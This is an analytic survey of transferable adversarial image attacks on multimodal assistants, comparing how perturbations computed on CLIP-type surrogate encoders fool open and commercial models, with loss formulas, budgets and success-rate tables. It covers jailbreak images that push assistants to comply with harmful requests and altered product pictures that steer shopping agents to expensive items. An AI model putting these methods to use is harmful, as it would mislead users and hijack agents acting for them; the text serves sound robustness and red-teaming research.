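The difference may also come from image preparation. If the larger encoders take larger images, shrinking those images for the victim could remove fine detail that the attack depends on. A test with matched image sizes would separate this effect from any difference between the encoders.

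A simpler possibility is that the attack didn't change the larger encoders' outputs very much. This seems unlikely for mPLUG-Owl2, because Wang and colleagues did substantial damage to it when they attacked its own encoder, though their attack was different and took ten times as many steps. To settle this, researchers would need to report how much each set of images harmed the assistant whose encoder was used to make it, then compare transfer between sets that did similar damage.

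### A shopping agent with other encoders

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) reports a smaller test that includes several ordinary encoders. The targets are shopping agents, which look at a screenshot of an online shop and choose where to click. The user asks for the cheapest item, and the attacker alters the picture of an expensive item so that the agent chooses it instead. The main benchmark has 200 scenarios, each with one cheap and one expensive item, and the perturbation budget is 8/255. The attack is designed to make the surrogate click on the expensive item and to move the encoder's vectors for that item towards those of typical low-cost goods.

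Qian and Kang then tried the attack with different victim encoders. It succeeded in 82% of cases with CLIP ViT-L/14, 52% with EVA-CLIP, 45% with SigLIP and 39% with InternViT. They call the comparison preliminary and the figures rounded. They interpret the results to mean that the attack partly exploits the particular way CLIP arranges its vectors. The order is consistent with that, since EVA-CLIP is a CLIP-type encoder and the other two differ more from CLIP.

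The probe doesn't include an error rate without an attack. If we use the 4% the paper reports for its main agents, the reuse share is 38% for EVA-CLIP, 47% for SigLIP and 55% for InternViT. These shares are much lower than most of those from the LLaVA experiments, and they would mean that roughly half of the attack's added success doesn't require the same encoder.

These numbers may be unreliable because the paper doesn't name the agent in which it tested the encoders, or say whether anyone retrained the projector and language model for each one. An assistant with a badly fitted encoder would make more mistakes even when nobody attacked it. If the SigLIP version chose the expensive item 20% of the time without an attack, its reuse share would be 68% instead of 47%.

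It is also unclear which model the 82% reference figure comes from. It equals the paper's result for Mobile-Agent-v2, which runs on Qwen-VL-Chat, but Mei and colleagues list Qwen-VL's encoder as CLIP-bigG, not CLIP ViT-L/14. The paper's other main agent runs on LLaVA-1.6, which does have a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, but the attack succeeded against that agent only 79% of the time. Both underlying assistants served as surrogates, so if either supplied the reference, *A* is again the success rate on a model the attacker used to compute the attack.

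A high *B* is easier to reach because the agent has only two items to choose from. An agent that couldn't tell which was cheaper would pick the expensive one about half the time, so success rates of 39% to 52% could come from confusion, without the attacker's chosen meaning carrying over to the new encoder. Random noise of the same size raised the rate on Mobile-Agent-v2 only to 7%, so the perturbation must have a more specific effect than noise. If the probe used all 200 scenarios, each percentage also has a margin of error of about seven points, so the ranking of encoders with similar rates is uncertain.

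### One victim and three surrogates

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, attacked the same victim model with images computed on different surrogates. The images, meant to make an assistant comply with harmful requests, succeeded 60% of the time when computed on CLIP, 55% on BLIP and 50% on SigLIP.

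The victim isn't named in this comparison, but it is almost certainly MiniGPT-4, because the 60% matches the paper's other results for that model. In those results, the success rate was already 45% when the picture accompanying each request was unaltered. The perturbations therefore added about 15 percentage points with CLIP, 10 with BLIP and 5 with SigLIP. The paper's main comparisons use 40 requests. If this one does too, each five-point gap between encoders is a difference of two requests, which is too few to rank them.

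Li and colleagues suggest that CLIP did best because its family is closer to the victim's encoder, but that the results with BLIP and SigLIP show closeness isn't the whole explanation. Both are plausible. CLIP may also have an advantage because the researchers developed their method on it, and the method's settings may suit CLIP better than the replacements.

This comparison can't be used to calculate a reuse share, because all three success rates are values of *B*. MiniGPT-4 contains EVA-CLIP, and none of the three surrogates has that encoder's weights. To get *A*, the researchers would also have had to compute images on EVA-CLIP and test them on the same requests.

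## Open assistants whose encoders differ from the attacker's

Fitting different encoders to one assistant isolates the encoder's effect, but researchers have done this with only a few encoders, most of them hardened. Released assistants allow a wider comparison because their developers chose different encoders and published the weights. A researcher can compute attack images on one public encoder, test them on many assistants, and see whether the assistants that contain that encoder are much easier to fool. But released assistants also differ in many other ways.

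### One surrogate and six assistants

Zhang and colleagues altered photographs using CLIP ViT-L/14 and tested them on six open assistants, two of which they list as using that encoder. The attacks were untargeted, with a budget of 8/255. Each assistant described the altered photographs in one sentence, and another model judged whether the description fitted the original photograph. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that didn't fit, for VT-Attack and the paper's own method, Grounding-Driven Attack (GDA). Kimi-VL is an assistant from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

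| Victim | Encoder | VT-Attack | GDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.0 | 55.4 |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 31.6 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Alibaba's own | 31.4 | 39.0 |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 27.6 | 38.6 |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 28.2 | 33.2 |

LLaVA is easier to fool than the four assistants with other encoders, but not by a wide margin. Attacks on those four succeed at 60% to 74% of the rate on LLaVA.

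These figures include ordinary mistakes, which can't be subtracted because the study gives no captioning error rate without an attack. Ordinary errors are presumably no more common than the lowest attack success rates in the paper, which were 16.0% on LLaVA, 19.0% on Qwen2.5-VL and 13.4% on InternVL3. With LLaVA as the same-encoder victim, GDA's reuse share is 30% for Qwen2.5-VL and 26% for InternVL3 if ordinary errors are zero, and 49% and 29% if they are at these rough upper limits.

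GDA's lead over VT-Attack is partly due to a looser limit on pixel changes. GDA finds the parts of the picture that best match a caption and lets the attacker change them more than the background. The limit averages 8/255, but at the paper's stated default setting it is 14.4/255 for a pixel with twice the average relevance. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same limit to every pixel, GDA succeeded on 48.8% of pictures with LLaVA, 31.2% with Qwen2.5-VL and 35.4% with InternVL3. These rates are close to VT-Attack's on the first two models and about four points higher on the third.

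### Whether LLaVA has the surrogate's exact encoder

OpenFlamingo's result is so much higher than LLaVA's that the two can't both be typical of a shared encoder. An earlier result suggests that LLaVA's is the atypical one. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, VT-Attack did similar damage to both, lowering the fit between caption and picture by 14.5 points on OpenFlamingo and 11.6 on LLaVA. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a similar score fell by 12.6 points on OpenFlamingo but only 1.2 on LLaVA. Zhang and colleagues used fewer optimisation steps, but that hardly weakened the attack on OpenFlamingo.

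The most likely reason is image size. OpenAI made LLaVA-1.5's 336-pixel encoder by further training a 224-pixel version of CLIP ViT-L/14. If the surrogate was the 224-pixel version, LLaVA used a further-trained version of the surrogate and received each image at a different size than the attacker had used.

OpenFlamingo may also be easier to disrupt for reasons unrelated to its encoder. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested OpenFlamingo and LLaVA with a perturbation computed without either assistant's encoder. They list both assistants with the same CLIP encoder and image size, but the perturbation reduced OpenFlamingo's caption score by 53% and LLaVA's by 30%. A difference of that size can explain only part of the gap in the VT-Attack results, where the fall was about ten times as large on OpenFlamingo as on LLaVA.

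The reuse share depends heavily on which of these two assistants is the same-encoder victim. For VT-Attack, ignoring ordinary errors, the share for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 is about 32% with LLaVA and 68% with OpenFlamingo. The first figure is probably too low, because LLaVA may not have the attacker's exact encoder. The second may be too high, because OpenFlamingo is a weak assistant that misclassified 54% of small pictures without an attack in another of the paper's tests.

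But OpenFlamingo's weakness doesn't fully explain the results. Zhang and colleagues also computed images by attacking the whole of BLIP-2, which contains EVA-CLIP. Those images fooled BLIP-2 84.4% of the time and OpenFlamingo 59.4%, whereas VT-Attack images computed on CLIP fooled BLIP-2 27.6% of the time and OpenFlamingo 99.8%. If OpenFlamingo were just easier to fool, it would have been more vulnerable than BLIP-2 in both tests. The 84.4% may partly reflect the attack's use of BLIP-2's projector and language model as well as its encoder.

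### Changing the surrogate and keeping LLaVA

Comparing surrogates on a single victim avoids most of these problems, because the victim's language model, image preparation and ordinary error rate stay the same. Zhang and colleagues did this with LLaVA:

| Surrogate | VT-Attack | GDA |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.0 | 55.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 28.4 | 36.6 |
| SigLIP | 28.4 | 34.2 |
| DINOv2-B | 19.2 | 19.6 |

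ViT-B/16 is a smaller CLIP encoder that OpenAI trained separately. Meta trained DINOv2 on images without captions. For GDA, replacing ViT-L/14 with ViT-B/16 gives a reuse share of 34% if LLaVA makes no ordinary errors and 48% if its ordinary error rate is at the upper limit of 16%. The figures are 38% and 54% for SigLIP, and 65% and 91% for DINOv2.

SigLIP does almost as well as the smaller CLIP encoder, although a different company trained it on different data with a different loss. DINOv2 does far worse, barely better than the weakest attacks. Encoders trained to match images with captions therefore seem to share weaknesses that DINOv2 mostly lacks. The encoders also differ in size and image resolution, so training may not account for the whole difference.

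One figure in the table may be wrong. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, the paper reports identical results for VT-Attack and the method by Cui and colleagues on all seven measures, six of them to four decimal places. Two different attacks are very unlikely to match this closely, so this is probably a copying error. GDA's figures aren't affected.

### How O-Attack works

The attacks above used one surrogate and a fairly small budget. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested stronger attacks on newer assistants. Their targeted method, O-Attack, alters one photograph so that an assistant describes a different picture the attacker has chosen. The attacker uses three CLIP encoders, two from OpenAI and a larger one from the non-profit LAION, and sends the assistant no trial queries.

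Earlier attacks of this kind usually match the altered picture to the target picture in each surrogate's final layer. O-Attack also uses several layers just before the final one. It converts each layer's summary vector with the surrogate's final projection, which makes the vector directly comparable with caption vectors. The attack then rewards similarity to the target picture and its caption, and penalises similarity to the original picture's caption.

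O-Attack varies the surrogates while computing the perturbation, to keep it from depending on accidental details. It randomly switches off some of the surrogates' internal values (dropout) and gradually raises the maximum amount of dropout. It also uses random crops of the pictures and mixes words from different captions.

Each step minimises a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mu_v + \lambda_v\sigma_v^2 + \alpha\left(-\mu_t + \lambda_t\sigma_t^2\right)$$

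Here $\mu_v$ is the average similarity to the target picture across all surrogates and crops, and $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of that similarity. The terms with *t* are the same quantities for the captions, and α and λ set the relative weights. An attack that works well on one surrogate and poorly on another has high variance, so the loss favours changes that work on all three surrogates.

The paper gives a mathematical argument for penalising variance. If a victim behaves like a reweighted mixture of the conditions the attacker tried, for example with more weight on one surrogate and less on another, then a high average and a low variance across those conditions guarantee a minimum level of success on that victim. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that similarity between the models' internal vectors doesn't prove that a victim resembles such a mixture.

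### Newer assistants and stronger attacks

Nie and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of pictures and a budget of 16/255. The victim described the altered picture and the target picture, and another model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a success. The table compares O-Attack with M-Attack, an older method that uses the same three surrogates but only their final layers. It includes four assistants with disclosed encoders and Seed 2.0, a ByteDance model that the researchers could reach only through its online interface.

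| Victim | Encoder | M-Attack | O-Attack | Growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | CLIP ViT-L/14, trained further | 73.9% | 95.5% | 7.5 times |
| InternVL3.5 | InternViT | 61.0% | 90.4% | 6.0 times |
| Qwen3-VL | SigLIP 2, trained further | 57.8% | 88.3% | 5.5 times |
| Gemma 3 | SigLIP-type, 896 pixels | 26.6% | 71.4% | 6.9 times |
| Seed 2.0 | Undisclosed | 12.6% | 49.2% | 6.7 times |

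LLaVA-1.6 has the highest success rate in the table, but encoder reuse can't explain it because none of the surrogates shares weights with its encoder. That encoder is a further-trained version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14, while the surrogates are OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 and LAION's ViT-g/14. The two OpenAI surrogates are the most closely related to it, as OpenAI trained them on the same data and by the same method as ViT-L/14. Every result in the table for a disclosed encoder is therefore a case of general transferability. The study includes no victim model with the same encoder as a surrogate, so its results can't be used to calculate how much of the attack's success comes from reuse.

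General transferability alone can evidently be very effective. O-Attack succeeded on about nine in ten pictures with InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, whose encoders don't come from CLIP. GDA managed only 39% to 41% on the earlier Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, even though O-Attack is targeted, which is normally harder. O-Attack's budget was twice as large, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since doubling GDA's budget to 16/255 raised its success on LLaVA-1.5 only to 66%. O-Attack's three surrogates and random crops probably contribute too. The two studies also judge success differently.

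MPCAttack, another attack in the comparison, uses DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B as surrogates in addition to the three CLIP encoders. InternVL3-1B is a small assistant from the same project as InternVL3.5, one of the victims. Against InternVL3.5, MPCAttack succeeded on 85.1% of pictures, compared with 84.1% for M-Attack-V2, which uses only CLIP encoders. Including a related model gave no obvious advantage, but the two methods differ in other ways, so MPCAttack may have gained from the related model and lost elsewhere.

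### Why the gap between victims shrinks

The gap in success rates between LLaVA-1.6 and Gemma 3 is 47 percentage points with M-Attack and 24 with O-Attack. M-Attack, the older of the two, already succeeded 73.9% of the time on LLaVA-1.6, so the rate there could rise by at most 26 points, while the rate on Gemma 3 could rise by 73. The smaller gap therefore doesn't establish that a better attack depends less on the similarity between surrogate and victim.

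One way to allow for this ceiling is to compare odds, the number of successes per failure. LLaVA-1.6's odds rise from 2.8 with M-Attack to 21.2 with O-Attack, and Gemma 3's rise from 0.36 to 2.5. LLaVA-1.6's odds are therefore 7.8 times Gemma 3's with M-Attack and 8.5 times with O-Attack, so by this measure the gap between the two assistants hasn't narrowed.

The last column of the table shows that O-Attack multiplied the odds by between 5.5 and 7.5 for all five victims, with no clear relation to the type of encoder. The gap between Gemma 3 and Seed 2.0 even grew, from 14 to 22 points, because both moved into the middle of the range, where multiplying the odds by the same factor adds more percentage points.

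The average similarity scores are less clear. The gap between LLaVA-1.6 and Gemma 3 fell from 0.31 to 0.17, even though these scores don't depend on a pass mark. But they may also have a ceiling, since the scoring instructions reserve 0.8 to 0.9 for descriptions with the same subject and highly related content, and LLaVA-1.6 already averaged 0.80 under O-Attack. Odds are also only one of several reasonable scales. Still, a ceiling can explain all of the shrinkage in the percentage gap, so that shrinkage is not evidence that better attacks have overcome the differences between encoders.

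### Other differences between the victims

The type of encoder explains the results poorly. Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 both have SigLIP-type encoders, but M-Attack's success rate is 31 points lower on Gemma 3, twice the gap between Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.6. Something other than the encoder family must be making Gemma 3 harder to attack.

**Image resolution.** The three CLIP surrogates take 224-pixel images. If the attacker saves the altered image at that size, Gemma 3's software enlarges it fourfold in each direction, to 896 pixels, which makes the perturbation smoother and four times coarser. Assuming 14-pixel patches, each patch then covers only 3.5 × 3.5 pixels of the attacker's image. Qwen3-VL accepts images of varying size, so it need not enlarge them as much.

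Tests by Huang and colleagues give mixed support for the idea that enlarging a perturbation weakens an attack. They enlarged a 224-pixel perturbation to 364 pixels for BLIP-2 and 448 pixels for a version of MiniGPT-4. Both contain EVA-CLIP, but BLIP-2 lost 64% of its caption score and MiniGPT-4 lost 29%, which fits the idea because MiniGPT-4's perturbation was enlarged more. However, LLaVA also lost only 30%, although the paper lists it as taking 224-pixel images, so the perturbation would not have needed enlarging. Other differences between assistants must therefore matter as well.

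Resolution can also make an attack look more successful than it is. Zhang and colleagues tested their images on questions about text in pictures:

| Victim | Wrong without an attack | Wrong under the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.2% | 59–64% |
| InternVL3 | 41.6% | 52–60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 19.4% | 53–58% |
| Kimi-VL | 8.0% | 51–56% |

Every attack, strong or weak, left Kimi-VL about equally bad at reading text. The most likely cause is that the attackers shrank the pictures to the surrogate's input size, which made small text illegible. LLaVA always shrinks pictures, which would explain why its error rate was high to begin with. GDA added 48 points of error on Kimi-VL and 13 on LLaVA. Taken at face value, these figures would put the reuse share far below zero. A test with shrunken but otherwise unaltered pictures would show how much of the effect comes from the perturbation.

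LLaVA-1.6 is the easiest model to attack in Nie and colleagues' table, even though it cuts large pictures into tiles. O-Attack's random crops may help the perturbation withstand tiling, because they force it to work on parts of the picture at different sizes.

The encoders in LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen3-VL were trained further, which could have moved them away from the surrogates or towards what all caption-trained encoders have in common. We can't tell which happened without results for the original encoders in otherwise identical assistants.

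**Quality and style of the answers.** Zhang and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten categories, includes each assistant's error rate without an attack, so the results can be corrected for differences in quality. GDA caused LLaVA to lose 63% of its correct answers, compared with 61% for InternVL3, 48% for Kimi-VL and 46% for Qwen2.5-VL. BLIP-2 lost 78%, more than LLaVA, although its encoder shares no weights with the surrogate. The pictures contain little detail, which may help an attack whatever the encoder.

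Short answers may raise the success rate in the study by Nie and colleagues. LLaVA-1.6 often gave brief descriptions, such as "A marina filled with boats." Brief descriptions of similar scenes can match easily because they contain fewer details that could differ. Seed 2.0 was often more specific. It described the altered marina picture as distorted and glitched, but still mentioned canal boats. Its low score could therefore come from a more robust encoder, a language model that detects visual damage, or the way the scoring treats such answers.

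### What separately trained encoders have in common

Encoders without shared weights can still organise pictures in similar ways. One measure of this is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Gupta and colleagues applied to language models. For each encoder, a researcher records the vectors for the same *n* pictures as the rows of a matrix *X*, then subtracts the average vector from every row. The CKA of two encoders is

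$$\text{CKA}(X_1, X_2) = \frac{\|X_2^\top X_1\|_F^2}{\|X_1^\top X_1\|_F\,\|X_2^\top X_2\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent way to calculate it is to make a table for each encoder showing how similar every picture is to every other, and then measure how well the two tables agree. If both encoders place dogs near cats and far from buses, their tables will be alike even if the vectors have different lengths or point in different directions. The result ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement.

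Nie and colleagues used CKA on 1,000 captioned photographs to compare the last five layers of two CLIP surrogates with those of the encoders in LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL3.5. Some pairs of slightly earlier layers were more similar than the final layers, for example between CLIP ViT-g/14 and InternVL3.5. CLIP's images and captions were also about as well aligned in several late layers as in the final one. O-Attack therefore uses other layers as well as the final one.

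The measurements can't show whether CKA predicts which assistants are easy to fool, because they cover only two victims and O-Attack succeeds on at least 90% of pictures against both. Gemma 3 would have been a better test. High CKA also doesn't guarantee shared weaknesses, as Gupta and colleagues showed with language models. CKA measures how similarly models arrange ordinary inputs, but an adversarial perturbation can push an input outside the range of ordinary ones. CKA is more relevant to an attack that makes one picture resemble another, because both encoders already represent the target in a similar way.

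In *VCP-Attack*, Zhao, Du and colleagues looked for structure shared by eight public encoders, all trained on captioned images. They compared the encoders on the same 1,000 pictures using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Across pairs of encoders, the ten directions with the most variation overlapped by 0.60 on average, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random ones about 0.01. The ten directions with the least variation overlapped by only 0.12. Some pairs were versions of one network for different image sizes, but too few to account for the high average.

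The shared directions cover a limited part of what the encoders represent. On average, one encoder's ten main directions captured only 17% of the variation in another's vectors. VCP-Attack compares pictures along the main directions alone, so that the perturbation depends less on details peculiar to one surrogate. It succeeded on 94.2% of pictures across seven assistants from the InternVL3, Ovis2 and Qwen2.5-VL families. When the researchers replaced the main directions with a compressed representation from a small neural network, the success rate fell only to 90.9%, so the attack benefits from the main directions but doesn't depend on them.

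### One perturbation for every picture

The most direct evidence that separately trained encoders share weaknesses comes from Huang and colleagues. Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each picture. Their method, X-Transfer, computes a single pattern δ and adds it to every picture, with a budget of 12/255. The pattern minimises the average similarity between the vectors for the altered and unaltered pictures:

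$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{sim}\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(x)\big)\right]$$

The attacker starts with a pool of up to 64 caption-trained encoders and uses only *k* of them at each step. It favours the encoders that the current pattern fools least, but occasionally returns to those it has used least. With a pool of 16, using one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 days on a graphics processor instead of 8.

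Huang and colleagues tested the pattern on nine encoders outside the pool and on four assistants whose encoders were also outside it. The table shows what percentage of its normal score each one lost. The first row is the average over the nine encoders and eight classification tests, and the other rows are for captioning photographs from the COCO collection.

| Victim | One surrogate | Pool of 16 | Pool of 64 |
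|---|---|---|---|
| Nine separate encoders | 48% | 69% | 76% |
| OpenFlamingo | 34% | 40% | 53% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9% | 21% | 30% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 12% | 23% | 29% |
| BLIP-2 | 19% | 45% | 64% |

None of the victims' encoders were in the pool, so these losses are due to general transferability. The pattern is the same for every photograph, so it can't depend on the details of a particular one. Damage increased with pool size in every row, as we would expect if a larger pool steers the pattern towards weaknesses that many encoders share.

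The attack's success varied with the kind of picture. The pattern from the largest pool removed 88% of the encoders' accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 63% on ImageNet, where the pictures are larger and more detailed. On average, the assistants lost less than the separate encoders, perhaps because describing a photograph doesn't always require choosing among many similar categories.

Training data probably helps explain what the encoders share. Many of the patterns look like buildings mixed with meaningless writing, which Huang and colleagues link to the images and captions the encoders learned from. When they used encoders trained on satellite and aerial images, the patterns looked like those images instead. Architecture also affects transfer. Patterns from vision transformers transferred to older convolutional encoders, but patterns from the convolutional encoders worked poorly on vision transformers.

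### Different regions of the same picture

Zhang and colleagues found that models rely on different parts of a picture, which seems to conflict with the evidence for common structure. The most important patches for LLaVA and CLIP overlapped no more than random selections would. The overlap between encoders (patches in both selections divided by patches in either) was also close to the random level of 0.11, at 0.16 for SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14 and 0.10 for SigLIP and CLIP ViT-B/16. Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks transfer poorly because a perturbation may disturb regions that the victim model hardly uses.

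Their own results suggest that this overlap predicts transfer poorly. LLaVA's important patches overlap about equally with those of CLIP ViT-L/14 (0.112) and CLIP ViT-B/16 (0.109), but GDA succeeds on 55.4% of pictures with ViT-L/14 as the surrogate and 36.6% with ViT-B/16. A perturbation usually covers the whole picture, so it can affect a victim even if the victim and the surrogate rely mostly on different patches. Two encoders can also represent a picture as similar to other pictures of dogs while relying on different parts of the dog.

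Where the attacker puts the largest changes still matters when the encoders differ. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to find the regions that best matched a caption, and hiding those regions damaged LLaVA's descriptions more than hiding random ones. Concentrating the perturbation there instead of spreading it evenly raised GDA's success by 7 points on LLaVA, and by 8 on Qwen2.5-VL and 6 on InternVL3, which use other encoders. The gains were probably similar because all three assistants rely on the main objects to describe the picture.

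## Commercial assistants whose encoders are undisclosed

Outsiders can upload a picture to most commercial assistants and read the answer, but they can't inspect the vision encoder. Researchers can still measure how often an attack works, and success rates have risen greatly since 2023. Explaining those rates is harder, because calculating a reuse share requires knowing which encoder the attacked assistant uses.

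### Bard and its competitors in 2023

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google’s Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, ran an early test of this kind. In September 2023 they altered 100 pictures with a budget of 16/255 and asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, to describe them. One of their attacks pushed each picture's vectors away from their original values in three public encoders at once:

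$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_{i=1}^{3} \|f_i(I+\delta) - f_i(I)\|_2^2$$

The first attack used three encoders: a plain vision transformer, CLIP, and the encoder in BLIP-2. The second used three whole assistants (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4) and tried to make them produce a chosen sentence. The researchers counted a success only if Bard got the main object wrong, for example by describing a panda's face as a woman's. Mistakes about colour, number or background didn't count.

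The encoder attack succeeded on 22% of the pictures and the whole-assistant attack on 10%. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because different assistants may have similar vision encoders but very different language models. Another possible reason is that the three assistants in the whole-assistant attack normally all use EVA-CLIP, so that attack varied the language model but exploited the weaknesses of only one encoder.

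The researchers then showed the images from the encoder attack to three other products:

| Assistant | Wrong without an attack | Wrong under attack | Refused to answer under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 0% | 22% | 5% |
| Bing Chat | 2% | 26% | 30% |
| GPT-4V | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| ERNIE Bot | 4% | 86% | 0% |

Some of these differences come from the product around the model. Bing Chat rejected 30 of the 100 pictures because it detected noise in them, and it misdescribed 26 of the other 70, or 37%. If it had also misdescribed the 30 it rejected, the rate would have been 56% of all the pictures. GPT-4V gave vague descriptions of altered pictures instead of refusing. The 86% rate for ERNIE Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu, may be because it shared an encoder with one of the surrogates or because its encoder was easy to disturb.

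### Why random crops and several surrogates help

M-Attack and FOA-Attack, two attacks from 2025, became the standard baselines for later work. Both are targeted and use the same three CLIP surrogates as O-Attack.

At each step, M-Attack crops a random region from the altered picture, resizes it for the surrogates, and adjusts the perturbation to move the crop's vectors closer to those of the target picture. Because the region changes at each step, a pattern that works only at one alignment with a surrogate's patch grid brings no lasting gain. The perturbation has to move the vectors toward the target's at many positions and sizes.

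O-Attack also uses random crops. Nie and colleagues found that using ten crops per step instead of three raised its average success rate across six assistants from 71.7% to 81.4%, but increased the time to compute each image from 86 seconds to about 245.

Several surrogates help for a related reason. Suppose that the gradient from surrogate *i* is the sum of a part *s* that would also mislead other encoders and a part $u_i$ that reflects that surrogate's own quirks. Averaging over *N* surrogates gives

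$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i = s + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i$$

If the quirks are independent and about equally large, the last term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, while *s* stays the same. With three surrogates, that term falls to about 58% of its original size. But three CLIP encoders are bound to share some quirks, because they all learned to match pictures with captions. Averaging can't remove a quirk that all three share and the victim lacks.

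FOA-Attack also matches individual patches. It uses optimal transport, a method for pairing two sets of items with the smallest total difference, so that a patch in one corner of the altered picture can match a similar patch elsewhere in the target. It also adjusts the weight of each surrogate during the computation. In tests by Nie and colleagues on GPT-5.4, FOA-Attack did modestly better than M-Attack, succeeding on 35.0% of pictures compared with 29.1%.

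The paper that introduced M-Attack reported in its title a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) reran the attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* and measured lower rates of 68.1% on GPT-4o and 23.0% on the newer GPT-5.4. A different success criterion may explain part of the gap on GPT-4o.

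### Success rates in 2026

Nie and colleagues tested commercial assistants the same way as the open ones, with a budget of 16/255. The Claude model was Sonnet 4.6, and the Gemini model was a preview of the lightweight 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Assistant | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 35.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 50.2% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 48.3% | 80.9% |

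All three attacks use the same surrogates, so the much higher rates in the last column come entirely from a better way of using them, not from new knowledge about the victims.

Even when an attack succeeds, the assistant's answer can contain traces of the original picture. In one example, the attack was meant to make a toy fire engine look like geese on water. Claude described two Canada geese in front of a colourful floating platform, and Gemini described a surreal composite of a duck and a toy-like structure.

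The misdirection also made assistants worse at answering questions about the original picture. On a separate set of 300 picture pairs, O-Attack lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 69.6% to 21.9%, and the average across six assistants from 60.7% to 16.1%.

Smaller budgets reduced success considerably. The averages in the next table cover the three assistants above plus Grok, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5:

| Budget | M-Attack, average of six | O-Attack, average of six | O-Attack on GPT-5.4 | O-Attack on Kimi K2.5 |
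|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 12.2% | 47.7% | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| 12/255 | 29.7% | 67.3% | 64.0% | 67.0% |
| 16/255 | 39.7% | 81.4% | 77.2% | 79.7% |

The assistants' ranking by attack success also depends on the perturbation budget. At 8/255, Kimi K2.5 was by far the hardest of the six to mislead, and attacks succeeded about twice as often on GPT-5.4. At 16/255, O-Attack succeeded slightly more often on Kimi K2.5 than on GPT-5.4. Using success rates to rank the assistants by their similarity to CLIP would therefore give a different order at each budget.

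Giving a model more time to reason didn't protect it reliably. Nie and colleagues tried five levels of reasoning effort on two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high effort, and the average similarity between the model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target rose from 0.60 to 0.65. If the test used about 100 pictures, as the round percentages suggest, the difference is only about six pictures. This is weak evidence that reasoning makes the attack more effective, but it does suggest that reasoning is a poor defence. A likely explanation is that the language model reasons about vectors the attack has already changed, so more reasoning can produce a more coherent description of the wrong picture.

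These results apply to the versions tested, at the time of testing. Nie and colleagues accessed the commercial models through an online service, and they warn against treating a result for one version as a measurement of another.

### Harder to steer but just as easy to confuse

A newer commercial model isn't necessarily harder to attack. Wang and colleagues compared successive versions of commercial models. Their own method, PRAF-Attack, first matches a coarse version of the target picture, then finer detail. It also matches vectors from the surrogates' intermediate layers. Its success rate fell from 92.5% of pictures on GPT-4o to 60.8% on GPT-5.4, and from 81.3% on Gemini 2.5 to 70.2% on Gemini 3.1, but rose from 69.2% on Claude 4.6 to 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

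The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 looks different under untargeted attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested four such attacks on both models, using three CLIP surrogates and randomly varied inputs. The table shows three of their results alongside two from Wang and colleagues.

| Attack | Aim | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | A chosen picture | 68.1% | 23.0% |
| PRAF-Attack | A chosen picture | 92.5% | 60.8% |
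| Dong and colleagues' 2023 method | Any wrong description | 45.7% | 53.3% |
| VT-Attack | Any wrong description | 64.3% | 63.7% |
| GDA | Any wrong description | 80.0% | 81.7% |

GPT-5.4 appears to be much harder to steer towards a chosen meaning than GPT-4o, but about as easy to confuse. OpenAI may have changed the encoder, and it may now represent images less like CLIP does. Altered images could then still disrupt it without conveying the intended meaning. Alternatively, the encoder may be much the same, and the new language model may describe damaged images differently.

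The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different pictures and budgets, and the untargeted results don't include an error rate for unaltered pictures. If GPT-5.4 writes more detailed descriptions than GPT-4o, they also contain more details that a judge could count as wrong.

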